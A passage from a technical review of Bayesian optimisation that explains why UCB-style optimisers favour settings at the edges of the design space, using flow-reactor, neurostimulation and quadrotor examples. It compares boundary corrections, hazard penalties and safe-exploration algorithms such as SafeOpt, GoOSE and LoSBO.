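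Other stimulation studies vary settings that have no dangerous extreme. *Efficiently searching through large tACS parameter spaces using closed-loop Bayesian optimization* applied a weak alternating current to volunteers, who judged the brightness of the flashes it made them see. The search covered more than 190 possible settings in five minutes. The flashes depended partly on the phase of the current, which is an angle and has no extreme value. In *Gaussian-process-based Bayesian optimization for neurostimulation interventions in rats*, Choinière, Guay-Hottin and colleagues (2024) used UCB to choose among 32 electrodes in a rat's motor cortex. An electrode on the outside of the array is at the edge of the design space, but choosing it does not raise the dose.

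Choinière and colleagues describe a method that could measure the drift before a live experiment. They replay the search many times on data from earlier experiments, each time with a different exploration weight, and keep the weight that leads to the best settings. A laboratory could use the same replays to count how often the search chooses the maximum dose at each weight.

### Counting edge choices in a flow reactor

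*Autonomous Flow Reaction Optimization Guided by NMR Spectroscopy and Advanced Bayesian Optimization* (Senthil Vel, Horbenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry experiment on real equipment and lists all the settings tried. The reactants flowed continuously through a heated 10 mL tube, and two optimisers varied the temperature, the reaction time and the ratio of the two reactants. One used a form of expected improvement to find good trade-offs between yield and throughput, the mass of product per hour. The other used UCB with the software's default weight of 2 to maximise throughput, and applied the group's screen for futile experiments. For its last five experiments, it also had to aim for a yield of at least 85%.

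The central starting point and the extreme values in the list imply limits of 20 and 50 °C, 5 and 60 minutes, and 1 and 2 equivalents of the reactant. The following counts compare the optimisers' choices with those limits, excluding the initial tests.

| | Expected improvement | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments chosen | 12 | 14 |
| At least one setting at a limit | 10 | 5 |
| At least one setting within 5% of a limit | 12 | 10 |
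| Number within 5% expected from random choice | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| All three settings at a limit | 1 | 0 |

In total, 22 of the 26 choices were within 5% of a limit, three times as many as random choice would give. But the highest throughput, 7.67 g per hour, also came near the limits, at 5 minutes and 50 °C. Throughput is the mass of product divided by time, so even a greedy rule would move towards the shortest reaction time as long as the yield didn't fall too much.

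The order of the choices is also evidence that the bonus alone did not drive UCB to the limits. UCB began from a single test in the centre, so the uncertainty should have been greatest towards the corners, yet its first four choices were all well inside the box. With so little data, the software may have used a short lengthscale, which would make σ almost equal everywhere away from the test. The fifth choice was the first to reach a limit, and later choices were mostly hot and fast, where the throughput was high. The screen for futile experiments also removed the longest reaction times as the best throughput rose.

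The expected-improvement optimiser went to the opposite limit first, choosing 60 minutes in three of its first five experiments. Throughput was low, but the yields were 81% to 85%, higher than in any of the initial tests. Because this optimiser also favoured high yields, its predictions alone could have led it to choose 60 minutes. One of these experiments was at a corner, with 60 minutes, 50 °C and equal amounts of the two reactants. It gave a lower yield and a lower throughput than the experiment before it.

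Refitting the models to the published results and repeating each choice with the uncertainty removed would separate the two causes. Until someone does this, the list shows that optimisers on real equipment often choose settings at the limits, but not that the exploration bonus causes those choices. It also shows nothing about danger, because 50 °C in a 10 mL tube is a mild extreme.

The earlier finding that half of one optimiser's experiments were futile is even weaker evidence of a drift toward the edges. In the supplement to that study, Senthil Vel, Spils and colleagues give the example of a reaction that could run for 1 to 10 minutes. Once the best throughput reaches 10 g per hour, every reaction longer than 1.5 minutes is futile, which includes most of the interior. They also found that UCB chose fewer futile experiments than the other acquisition functions in their simulated reactions,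 and they suggest its optimism as a possible reason. If that is right, the optimism that leads UCB to uncertain settings can also keep it away from futile ones.

### Equipment without published counts

Other campaigns provide only anecdotal evidence. In *Continuous flow synthesis of pyridinium salts accelerated by multi-objective Bayesian optimization* (2023), the researchers raised the upper temperature limit partway through the search to show that their software could handle the change. The abstract does not give the number of experiments the optimiser then ran near the new limit. In a case like this, people decide to allow hotter conditions, and the optimiser can only choose experiments within the limits they set.

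There seem to be no published counts of how often an unrestrained optimiser chose settings at the limits in work on materials growth, particle accelerators or robots. The review by Wakabayashi and Otsuka covers thin films, batteries, alloys and catalysts, but gives no rate of failed or unsafe runs at the edges of the search range. Some of the best-documented runs on real robots and accelerators used a safety algorithm or a limit on step size, so they cannot show where the uncertainty bonus would have led without these restraints.

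## Changing the uncertainty estimate or the bonus

The zero-variance kernel from the stimulation study is one of several ways to weaken the exploration bonus at the edges. Some methods change the model so that its estimated uncertainty is lower there, while others change how the acquisition function uses the model. Their designers mostly wanted faster searches, so the published comparisons usually measure the quality of the best result, and only a few count the tests at the edge.

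### Telling the model that results get worse towards the edge

Siivola and colleagues assume that the best setting is not on the boundary, in which case results should get worse as a setting approaches its limit. They give the model this information through virtual observations, which are data points that no experiment produced. Each round goes as follows:

1. The software finds the setting with the best acquisition score.
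2. If that setting is more than 1% of the range away from every limit, the laboratory tests it as usual.
3. Otherwise nobody runs the test. The software moves the point onto the limit and adds a virtual observation there, stating that the result is getting worse in the outward direction.
4. The software refits the model and chooses again.

The virtual observation specifies only the sign of the slope. In the reactor example, higher yields are better, so the model multiplies the probability of each candidate curve by Φ(−f′/ν), where f′ is the curve's slope at the 120 °C limit, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ν is a very small number. This factor is close to 1 for curves that fall at the limit and close to 0 for curves that rise there. The result is no longer a Gaussian process, so the software has to approximate it.

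At a weight of 2, the reactor's optimiser proposes 120 °C, which triggers a virtual observation. About 47% of the curves possible under the model were still rising there, and the observation rules them out. The predicted yield at 120 °C drops from −0.03 to −0.31, but σ drops only from 0.87 to 0.81. The highest score near the limit is now 1.35, at 117 °C, so the next test is at 80 °C, which scores 1.40.

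At a weight of 4, the limit would still score 2.94, compared with about 1.84 in the interior, because knowing that the yield is falling does little to narrow down its value. Siivola and colleagues note that virtual observations reduce the variance less than real ones, so the optimiser may return to the same limit. If it does, an adaptive version of their method deletes the virtual observation and runs the test.

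They compared both versions with standard optimisation. On 100 random functions with three settings, both did at least as well as the standard method, and their results varied less between runs. Both also did better when tuning two settings of a neural network's training algorithm. On 14 benchmark functions without minima on the border, the basic version did better than the standard method, and the adaptive version did about as well. When they put the best setting on the border, the basic version did somewhat worse than the standard method. They illustrate the reduction in boundary tests with one example of 15 choices and give no counts for the larger comparisons.

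A simpler approach is to give the model a bowl-shaped prior mean that predicts poor results at the edges. Siivola and colleagues warn that this works badly when the true function has several peaks or is far from bowl-shaped.

### Mirror images beyond the limit

The mirror-image kernel that Bånkestad and colleagues used to check the cause of the boundary effect acts as if there were tests beyond the limits. For a setting that runs from 0 to 1, it replaces the ordinary kernel κ with

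k(x, x′) = Σₙ [κ(x − x′ + 2n) + κ(x + x′ + 2n)]

where n runs over the whole numbers, negative ones included. The added terms are the correlations with reflections of x′ in the two limits, and with reflections of those reflections. The kernel is then divided by √(k(x, x) k(x′, x′)), because otherwise the prior variance would be higher near the limits and would work against the correction.

In the reactor, the test at 95 °C gains a mirror image at 145 °C, which lowers σ at 120 °C from 0.87 to 0.72. The optimiser now chooses the 120 °C limit only at weights above about 2.1, up from 1.6. With a second setting and a full grid of tests, σ at the hot, concentrated corner falls from 0.97 to 0.88, but that corner is still by far the most uncertain place.

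The measured effect is also modest. Bånkestad and colleagues repeated their diagnostic and counted how often variance maximisation chose a point within 0.05 of the boundary. Compared with the ordinary kernel, the mirror-image kernel removed this much of the excess over random choice:

| Number of settings | Share of excess boundary choices removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 28% |

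The correction is partial because an image repeats an existing test and so adds no independent information. Jarl and colleagues also say that the kernel changes the variance at the edge but not how much of the design space a test there gives information about.

### Cylinders and spheres

*BOCK* changes the geometry instead. It describes each setting x by its distance r from the centre of the design space and its direction a, and multiplies a kernel for each:

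k(x, x′) = k_r(r, r′) · k_a(a, a′)

This turns a ball into a cylinder, in which a thin shell near the surface takes up no more room than one near the centre. A further adjustment, learned from the data, can stretch distances near the centre and compress those near the edge. The uncertainty at a candidate then depends mainly on whether earlier tests lay in the same direction. In a reactor with several settings, a test partway towards the hot, concentrated corner would remove much of the uncertainty at the corner.

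The method assumes that the best setting is near the centre. On the Rosenbrock function with 20 settings, where the minimum is 0, it reached an average of 48, compared with 230 for the best ordinary kernel. On the Levy function with 100 settings, it did worse, at 6.8 compared with 2.2. The paper does not report how many tests were near the boundary.

One variant of *BOCK* adds a dummy data point on the boundary, in the same direction as the candidate. The point has no result, so it lowers only the variance. This improved the Rosenbrock result from 129 to 87 with 100 settings, but made the result slightly worse with 20 and 50 settings. In the reactor, a dummy test at 120 °C would reduce σ there to zero, as if the yield were known, even though nobody has tried that temperature.

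Linear models need a stronger correction because their uncertainty has no ceiling. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* first centres and rescales the settings to give a vector z, then maps z onto a sphere with one extra dimension:

P(z) = (2z, ‖z‖² − 1) / (‖z‖² + 1)

The model is linear in P(z), which always lies on the sphere. Every point on the sphere is equally far from its centre, so moving outward in the box no longer raises the prior variance. The prediction can also peak inside the range. For example, with one setting z from −1 to 1 and weights of ½ and −1 on the two coordinates of P(z), the prediction is 1 at z = ½, ½ at z = 1 and −½ at z = −1.

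In the paper's test on a car-design problem with 124 settings, the ordinary linear model put nearly all of them exactly at a limit, while the spherical model put about 75% there. On a classifier-tuning problem with 388 settings, the spherical model reduced the share from nearly 100% to about zero. It also matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 settings. The ordinary linear model had failed on several of these. Using the same spherical mapping with a squared-exponential kernel hardly changed performance.

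### Weighting the bonus by position

All these methods change the model's predictions along with its uncertainty. Bånkestad and Sjölund keep the predictions as they are and multiply the bonus by a weight g(x) that depends on position:

score(x) = μ(x) + β g(x) σ(x)

The reactor's optimiser would stay inside the range only if g at 120 °C were below 0.86 with an exploration weight of 2, or below 0.56 with a weight of 4.

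Their main way of choosing g is geometric equalisation, which Jarl and colleagues had introduced for mapping a function rather than finding its best setting. The software generates many evenly spread designs with the same number of tests as the real one, computes σ(x) for each and takes the average, m(x). With x_c as the centre of the box, the weight is

g(x) = m(x_c) / m(x)

If σ at a corner is on average twice as high as at the centre, the corner gets a weight of ½. The weight g(x) times the average σ, m(x), is then the same everywhere, so no position has an advantage just because of where it lies. A large gap between the actual tests still raises the bonus, because σ(x) is calculated from those tests.

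Even with equal average bonuses, some regions are chosen more often than others. A second weight, uniform allocation, corrects for this. The software simulates choices based on the bonus alone and lowers the weight where they cluster, until they are spread roughly evenly through the box. A third, efficiency-oriented weight favours places where a test would remove a lot of uncertainty elsewhere relative to the uncertainty at the place itself. None of the weights depends on the measured results, so Bånkestad and Sjölund trained small neural networks in advance to supply them.

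They tested the weights on nine benchmark functions with two to six settings and on two robot-pushing simulators, with an exploration weight of 2 and 100 runs each. Every rule solved one of the functions completely. On all the other tasks, each weighted rule had lower regret than the unweighted one after 2(D + 2) evaluations, where D is the number of settings (10 evaluations for three settings). The advantage ranged from less than 10% to about 40% of the initial regret, and it later shrank or disappeared on several functions. The table gives the average final regret on six of the tasks, where lower is better.

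| Task (settings) | Unweighted | Geometric | Uniform | Efficiency | Standard UCB | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styblinski–Tang (3) | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.192 | 0.115 | 0.179 | 0.465 |
| Levy (4) | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.165 |
| Michalewicz (5) | 5.370 | 4.628 | 4.854 | 4.639 | 3.224 | 5.145 |
| Hartmann (6) | 0.286 | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.166 | 0.153 | 3.359 |
| Robot pushing (3) | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
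| Robot pushing (4) | 0.266 | 0.146 | 0.159 | 0.137 | 0.243 | 0.297 |

The robot task with four settings is the strongest evidence for weighting. The unweighted rule did only slightly better than random search, and the weighted rules roughly halved its regret, even though the best setting was fairly close to a face of the box. Most of the other tasks have their best setting in the interior, which favours any rule that spends less time at the boundary.

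Standard UCB also has no position weight, but it estimates the lengthscale in its bonus from the data, while the other four rules fix it. Standard UCB had the lowest average regret of the five rules on Michalewicz and the six-setting Hartmann function, so a suitable lengthscale can matter more than the position weight. It also visits corners less. In the controlled landscape with three settings and a weight of 4, it chose corners 8 times as often as their volume would predict, while the unweighted rule with the fixed lengthscale chose them 24 times as often.

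The weights are calculated for a complete, symmetrical box. If a laboratory cuts off the hot, concentrated corner with a joint limit on heat production, the cut creates a new edge with tests on only one side. The weights would not fully correct the high uncertainty along this new edge, and Bånkestad and Sjölund say that constrained regions may need their own weights.

### Judging a test by what it reveals elsewhere

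Integrated variance reduction and expected predictive information gain already score a test by the uncertainty it would remove across the whole design space. In the reactor, integrated variance reduction is highest at about 112 °C and, by symmetry, at 28 °C. A test at 112 °C would lower the average variance over the range by 0.078, compared with 0.072 for a test at 120 °C. Moving the test inward from 120 °C to 112 °C would avoid decomposition if the mixture decomposed at 115 °C, but not if it decomposed at 105 °C.

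These criteria ignore the predicted result, so they suit a laboratory that wants to map the response rather than find the best setting. Jarl and colleagues found that, for mapping, the two criteria and geometric equalisation all avoided the losses due to boundary tests. With equalisation, the variance rule accumulated 8% to 14% less error than farthest-point sampling. It also took 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the two criteria, which need a new sum over the design space in every round.

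Lookahead extends the idea to later choices by selecting the test that should lead to the best result after several more. Computing a full plan is intractable, so Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, build a tree of possible outcomes and optimise all the decisions in it together. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) found that planning several steps ahead generally gave better results than planning one. Yue (2019), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, warns that planning further ahead makes the search more dependent on a model that may be wrong. None of the three papers reports whether lookahead reduces the number of tests at the edge, though the two-step rule in the initial-point experiments needed slightly fewer experiments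 in total.

Lowering the exploration weight and running more initial tests are easier with existing software, though a low weight makes the search greedier. Extra initial tests help most near the edge, at settings already known to be safe. If the chemist tests 110 °C and gets the predicted yield, σ at the 120 °C limit falls from 0.87 to 0.32, and the score there is only 0.62 at a weight of 2.

### Fewer edge tests are not the same as safe ones

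If one of these methods worked perfectly, the optimiser would choose corners only in proportion to their volume. In Bånkestad and Sjölund's landscape with three settings, the corner regions made up 2.5% of the space, so a run of 40 experiments would still include one corner test on average. If only one of the eight corners was dangerous, as in the cooling example, about one run in eight would reach it. That is a large improvement on a rule that spends most of its early tests in corners, but a laboratory that repeats such searches would still reach the dangerous corner before long.

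The methods also discourage tests at all edges of the design space equally, whether the mixture is cold and dilute or hot and concentrated, because they use only the shape of the space and assumptions about where good results lie. They can even move tests towards a hazard, as in the methane example.

The weighted rules also work poorly when the best setting is at the edge. In the controlled landscape, they found a target near a corner much less often than the default rule did. The best setting could easily be near the edge in a real laboratory, since the flow reactor's highest throughput was close to its limits on temperature and reaction time. The weighted rules are therefore a poor choice when a chemist knows that results improve towards a limit, because they assume the opposite.

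Methods that change the model carry a further risk if the laboratory also uses the model to judge safety. Bånkestad and colleagues point out that high uncertainty near the boundary makes it harder for a safe-exploration method to certify settings there as safe. Lowering that uncertainty with mirror images or dummy data would make certification easier without any new measurements. Position weights avoid this problem because they leave the model's uncertainty unchanged.

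### A penalty for hazard

The optimiser can take hazard into account if somebody adds it to the score:

score(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x) − λ h(x)

Here h(x) is an estimate of the hazard, from 0 to 1, and λ converts it into units of yield. For the reactor, h could be estimated by comparing the heat the mixture produces with the heat the coolant can remove. The trial of brain stimulation for facial pain used a related penalty on high-energy settings. An established literature, including *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021), covers experiments that differ in cost. Hazard differs from cost because a laboratory can budget for costs that add up across experiments, whereas a burst vessel ends the search.

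A penalty at 120 °C alone would only move the next test to 119 °C. The penalty could instead rise steadily from zero at 100 °C to its full value, λ, at 120 °C. At a weight of 2, the 120 °C limit scores 1.70 without the penalty, and the best interior temperature, about 81 °C, scores 1.45. A full penalty of just over 0.25, about a quarter of a prior standard deviation of yield, is therefore enough to keep the next test in the interior.

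The penalty needed to keep the limit's score below the interior's grows by about 0.64 for each unit of exploration weight, because σ is that much higher at 120 °C than at 81 °C. It has to be about 0.9 at a weight of 3 and 1.5 at a weight of 4. A penalty of 0.5 is twice what the chemist needs at a weight of 2, but it fails once the weight passes 2.4. GP-UCB's weight starts at 3.9 in this example and rises from there, so that penalty would fail in the first round.

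A larger penalty may only delay the test at the hot limit. With a penalty of 1 and a weight of 4, the hot limit scores 2.43 and the cold limit, which has no penalty, scores 2.81, so the optimiser tests the cold limit, 20 °C, first. If the yield there is as predicted, little uncertainty remains at the cold end, and the hot limit outscores the interior by 2.43 to 1.91.

Multiplying the penalty by the exploration weight solves this particular problem. The score becomes μ(x) + β(σ(x) − h(x)), and 120 °C scores lower than 81 °C at any weight if h(120 °C) is at least 0.64. But GP-UCB's guarantee no longer holds, because it relies on the full bonus to ensure that the optimiser never misses the best setting.

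A high enough predicted yield will always outweigh either kind of penalty. If a test at 110 °C gave a yield of 1.5, the predicted yield at 120 °C would rise to 1.9, and at a weight of 2 the limit would score 2.5. Even a fixed penalty of 1 would not stop the optimiser from choosing it. Trading danger against yield is reasonable when the danger is wear on a heating element or a wasted sample, but not when it is an explosion.

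The penalty also depends on the accuracy of h. If the chemist's formula misses a decomposition reaction that starts at 105 °C, the optimiser will treat 107 °C as nearly free of hazard. When nobody can write the formula in advance, the laboratory has to learn the hazard from measurements, and the model will be uncertain about hazard as well as yield.

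## Safe exploration with an explicit safety constraint

To learn a hazard from measurements, safe exploration needs a safety margin, a measurable quantity that must stay above zero, such as the vessel's pressure limit minus the highest pressure reached during a run. A second model predicts this margin at untested settings, and the optimiser may run a setting only if a pessimistic estimate of its margin is still positive. Uncertainty therefore raises a setting's score for yield but makes the setting harder to approve:

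Yield score: μ(x) + β σ(x)

Safety test: μₛ(x) − βₛ σₛ(x) ≥ 0

Here μₛ and σₛ are the predicted margin and its standard deviation, and βₛ sets the degree of pessimism. If both models have a standard deviation of 0.87 at 120 °C and both weights are 2, uncertainty adds 1.73 to the yield score there and subtracts 1.73 from the margin.

Safe exploration is for experiments whose safety limits are unknown in advance. Known limits are straightforward to enforce, as the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes.

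### How SafeOpt chooses a test

The standard algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed with uses such as spinal cord stimulation in mind. Their version has a single model, and a setting counts as safe if the objective itself stays above a threshold. For a reactor, a threshold on yield alone is not enough. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, extended the algorithm so that each safety quantity has its own model. Each round then has these steps:

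1. The user supplies at least one setting already known to be safe. This happens once, before the first round.
2. The software fits one model to the measured yields and another to the measured margins.
3. It computes the lower confidence bound on the margin, μₛ − βₛσₛ, at every setting. The settings where this bound is at least zero, together with the known safe ones, form the safe set.
4. It finds the expanders. These are safe settings where a test with a very good margin would allow the model to add new settings to the safe set.
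5. It finds the potential maximisers. These are safe settings whose upper bound on yield is at least as high as the best lower bound on yield in the safe set.
6. The laboratory tests whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest confidence interval.

The original algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most the margin can change per unit of distance. If the lower bound on the margin at one safe setting is 1.0 and L is 0.1 per °C, every temperature within 10 °C is safe too. Berkenkamp and colleagues drop this constant in practice and rely on the confidence bounds alone, because a wrong value of L makes the search either too cautious or unsafe.

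Suppose the chemist measured safety margins of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 prior standard deviations at 45, 70 and 95 °C. The margin model has the same kernel, lengthscale and zero prior mean as the yield model, and both weights are 2.

| Temperature | Yield score | Predicted margin | σ | Lower bound on margin | In the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.88 | no |
| 29 °C | 0.34 | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.09 | yes |
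| 82.5 °C | 1.44 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 0.74 | yes |
| 104 °C | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.06 | yes |
| 107.5 °C | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.51 | −0.31 | no |
| 120 °C | 1.70 | 0.37 | 0.87 | −1.36 | no |

In whole degrees, the safe set runs from 29 to 104 °C. UCB's choice, 120 °C, has a positive predicted margin but fails the test because the prediction is too uncertain. Restricted to the safe set, UCB would select about 81 °C next.

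Sui and colleagues report that GP-UCB, which has no such restriction, failed to stay safe in their experiments.

### The drift that remains

SafeOpt tests 29 °C first, not 81 °C. The potential maximisers run from 65 to 104 °C, but the most uncertain setting in either group is 29 °C, an expander. If the results there match the predictions, the whole cold end joins the safe set, and the next test is at 104 °C, the hottest temperature in the safe set. If the margin there is also as predicted, the safe set extends to 114 °C, and the third test is at 114 °C.

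The optimiser still selects settings at the edge, but now at the edge of the safe set, close to the hazard limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that their algorithm explores almost exclusively at first, because with many common kernels the most uncertain settings lie on the boundary of the safe set. The safety constraint does make the optimiser approach the limit in steps. UCB would have jumped from 95 to 120 °C, whereas SafeOpt goes to 104 and then to 114 °C, and a poor margin at 104 °C would stop it there.

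Each test at the edge of the safe set still carries some risk. Where the lower bound at a weight of 2 is exactly zero, the true margin has a 2.3% chance of being negative under the model. Twenty independent tests like this would have a 37% chance of at least one violation. In practice the tests are not independent, and later ones often lie well inside the safe set, but a constant weight limits only the risk per test, not the risk over the whole search. As with fixed limits, heater overshoot adds to the risk.

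At the cold end, the test excludes harmless settings. The chemist may know that almost nothing happens at 20 °C, but the lower bound there is −0.88. This is the certification problem that Bånkestad and colleagues noted, and the prior mean of zero makes it worse. When a second setting is added, σ at the cold, dilute corner is 0.97, so it stays outside the safe set unless the model predicts a margin of at least 1.94 there. The chemist can correct this by listing the cold settings as safe from the start.

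Raising the prior mean would also admit them, but this is dangerous because a prior mean above 2 would make the lower bound positive at every temperature before anyone had run a test.

### Expanding only where it helps

The test at 29 °C is wasted, because yields are poor on the cold side. A later algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then optimises within it, but this does not reduce the expansion. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) show an example in which StageOpt keeps testing close to the safety limit although the best setting is already known to be safe. They say that SafeOpt also explores the whole safe set even when the task doesn't require it.

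Their alternative, GoOSE, works as an add-on to an ordinary optimiser:

1. The optimiser proposes a setting from an optimistic safe set, which leaves out only settings that are almost certainly unsafe.
2. If the proposal is in the ordinary, pessimistic safe set, the laboratory runs it.
3. Otherwise GoOSE runs safe tests that help to determine whether the proposal is safe.
4. Once the answer is clear, the laboratory either runs the proposal or removes it from the optimiser's options.

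Turchetta and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like SafeOpt's, there is a high probability that GoOSE makes only safe tests. They also report that it needed much less data in their experiments.

How much GoOSE reduces the drift depends on the optimiser that proposes the experiments. With an exploration weight of 1, UCB proposes about 80 °C, which is in the safe set and far from its rim, so the laboratory runs it. With a weight of 2, UCB proposes 120 °C. The upper bound on the margin there is 2.1, so the optimistic safe set includes it, and GoOSE starts testing from the hot rim towards 120 °C. It avoids the wasted test at 29 °C but still approaches the hazard, because the exploration bonus led UCB to propose 120 °C. Lowering the exploration weight is therefore useful even with a safety constraint.

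Information-based variants choose the safe test expected to reveal the most about the best safe setting. They therefore compare a test at the edge of the safe region with tests that are more informative about yield, as the integrated criteria for mapping a function do.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small four-rotor drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each experiment, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The optimiser adjusted two numbers in the drone's controller, starting from a safe but sluggish pair. The kernel parameters stayed fixed, and the confidence weight was 2.

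In the first series, the only safety constraint was a minimum level of performance. The performance measure penalised large control inputs as well as errors in position. The permitted range deliberately included values that were certain to make the drone crash. In 30 flights the algorithm tested no unsafe values and found a controller with a smooth, fast response. It first tested values close to the starting pair, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated around the best values.

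A second series used a different controller and measured performance only by the error in position. With a constraint on performance alone, the algorithm moved to increasingly aggressive settings because they brought the drone to its target faster. These settings also amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. Performance stayed good right up to the crash and then dropped abruptly, which the smooth model could not represent.

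They then added a second margin, 0.5 radians per second minus the drone's highest angular velocity, because fast rotation is an early sign of instability. The manoeuvre needs about 0.4 radians per second, so even good settings had a margin below 0.1 radians per second. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped before any violation and improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

In a third series, the drone flew a circle of 1 metre radius at 1 metre per second. The algorithm had to keep both position error and rotation within limits, and it again tested only safe values. The researchers then raised the speed in steps, using what the model had learned at lower speeds, and reached 1.8 metres per second before the position error became too large.

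These flights are good evidence that the method can work on real hardware with two settings, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate. The crash is more useful to a chemist, because the algorithm satisfied its constraint but the constraint was on the wrong quantity. A reactor whose only safety constraint is a minimum yield would have the same weakness.

### What the guarantee requires

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test SafeOpt runs is safe and the search eventually comes within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable result. A result is reachable if a chain of safe steps leads to it from the starting point. In the methane example, an optimiser that starts at 2% cannot safely cross the flammable band, so the guarantee does not cover the best setting if it lies at 18%.

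The proof also needs the confidence bounds to hold everywhere, which depends on how complicated the margin function is. The theory measures complexity by a norm that belongs to the kernel. Roughly, the more sharply a function bends within one lengthscale, the larger its norm. The user must supply a number B that the norm does not exceed. A recent version of the weight, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend, is

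βₛ = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ))

R bounds the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, and K is again the table of kernel values between tests. Without noise, the second term disappears and the weight is B.

The reactor shows why B is hard to choose. The smoothest function through the three measured margins has a squared norm of yᵀK⁻¹y = 4.89, where y now lists the margins. The norm of the true margin function is therefore at least 2.2. But if the margin fell to −1 at 110 °C, the norm would be at least 3.5, and the three tests are consistent with both cases. A larger B is safer but slows the search. With B = 10, the hottest temperature in the safe set is 97 °C, only 2 °C above the hottest test.

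The original weight, which Sui and colleagues used in their proof, is even more cautious. With an information gain of 1 and a failure probability of 10%, their formula already gives a weight of about 60 in the first round. At that weight, the reactor's safe set would contain no untested whole-degree temperatures.

The kernel has to be right as well. If the chemist sets the lengthscale to 40 °C instead of 20 °C, the lower bound at 120 °C rises from −1.36 to just above zero, and the whole hot end enters the safe set without any new test. Refitting the lengthscale to the data can cause this error. The three margins lie on a straight line, so 40 °C scores higher than 20 °C in a standard maximum-likelihood fit. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the kernel's parameters before the first experiment and choosing short lengthscales, which require extra tests but keep the bounds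 valid.

No smooth kernel can represent a true jump. Suppose the mixture starts to decompose abruptly at 110 °C. The test at 104 °C would show a normal margin, the safe set would grow to 114 °C, and the laboratory would run the next experiment there. A chemist needs a margin that shrinks before an accident, as it did for the drone's rotation.

### How often the bounds fail

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical weight with a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, so the proof of safety no longer applies. They also measured the consequences.

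They first generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and fitted a model to 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With a weight of 2, the true function left the confidence band at one or more points in 27% of cases on average. This overstates the problem for predictions near the data, because the data covered only a quarter of the range they checked. A safe optimiser that expands its safe set also extrapolates, though usually over shorter distances.

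They then ran the 20-round search 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a single adjustable setting. Performance in the table is the value at the setting the model ranked best, divided by the highest possible value, after subtracting the safety threshold from both.

| Rule for the safe set | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
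|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

With the correct bound, no runs violated the safety constraint, but almost a third never started. Doubling the bound raised that share to more than two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm therefore can't ensure safe exploration just by choosing a very large bound, because the search may not move at all.

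Violations also occurred with the correct norm when the model's lengthscale was four times too long. Fiedler and colleagues report a rate of 12.57% over all runs but 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the 1% that the method was set to allow.

### Replacing the norm with a slope

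The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. After a test at x with measured margin y, every setting x′ with

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0

joins the safe set, where E is the largest possible measurement error and L the steepest possible slope. In the reactor, with E = 0.1 and L = 0.1 per °C, the margin of 1.0 at 95 °C makes temperatures up to 104 °C safe, the same limit as before. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test, so a poor kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If E and L are correct, every test is safe with certainty and not just with high probability.

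A slope is easier to discuss with an engineer than a norm, but it can still be hard to bound. With the activation energy of 80 kJ/mol used for the cooling example, heat production rises about 13 times as steeply with temperature at 120 °C as at 80 °C. A slope estimated from mild conditions would therefore be far too low for the hot end, but using one steep enough for the hot end would make the search very slow at mild temperatures. Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating L during the search, because the tests this requires would themselves have to be safe. In their experiments they calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the zero violations do not show what happens when a user guesses L wrong. There is also no proof that the algorithm will find the best reachable setting.

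*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead deliberately over-estimates the norm from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, but does so locally so that the search can explore more freely where the function is smooth. Any such estimate must assume that the untested region resembles the tested one in some way. In the reactor, no calculation based on the three margins alone can rule out a collapse at 110 °C.

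*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive a bound on the norm from what they typically know about a system. It concludes that algorithms whose safety depends on such a bound cannot be guaranteed safe in practice. Much of the newer work still assumes one. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the approach to several interacting machines but requires an upper bound on the norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for different kinds of noise but takes the norm as known.

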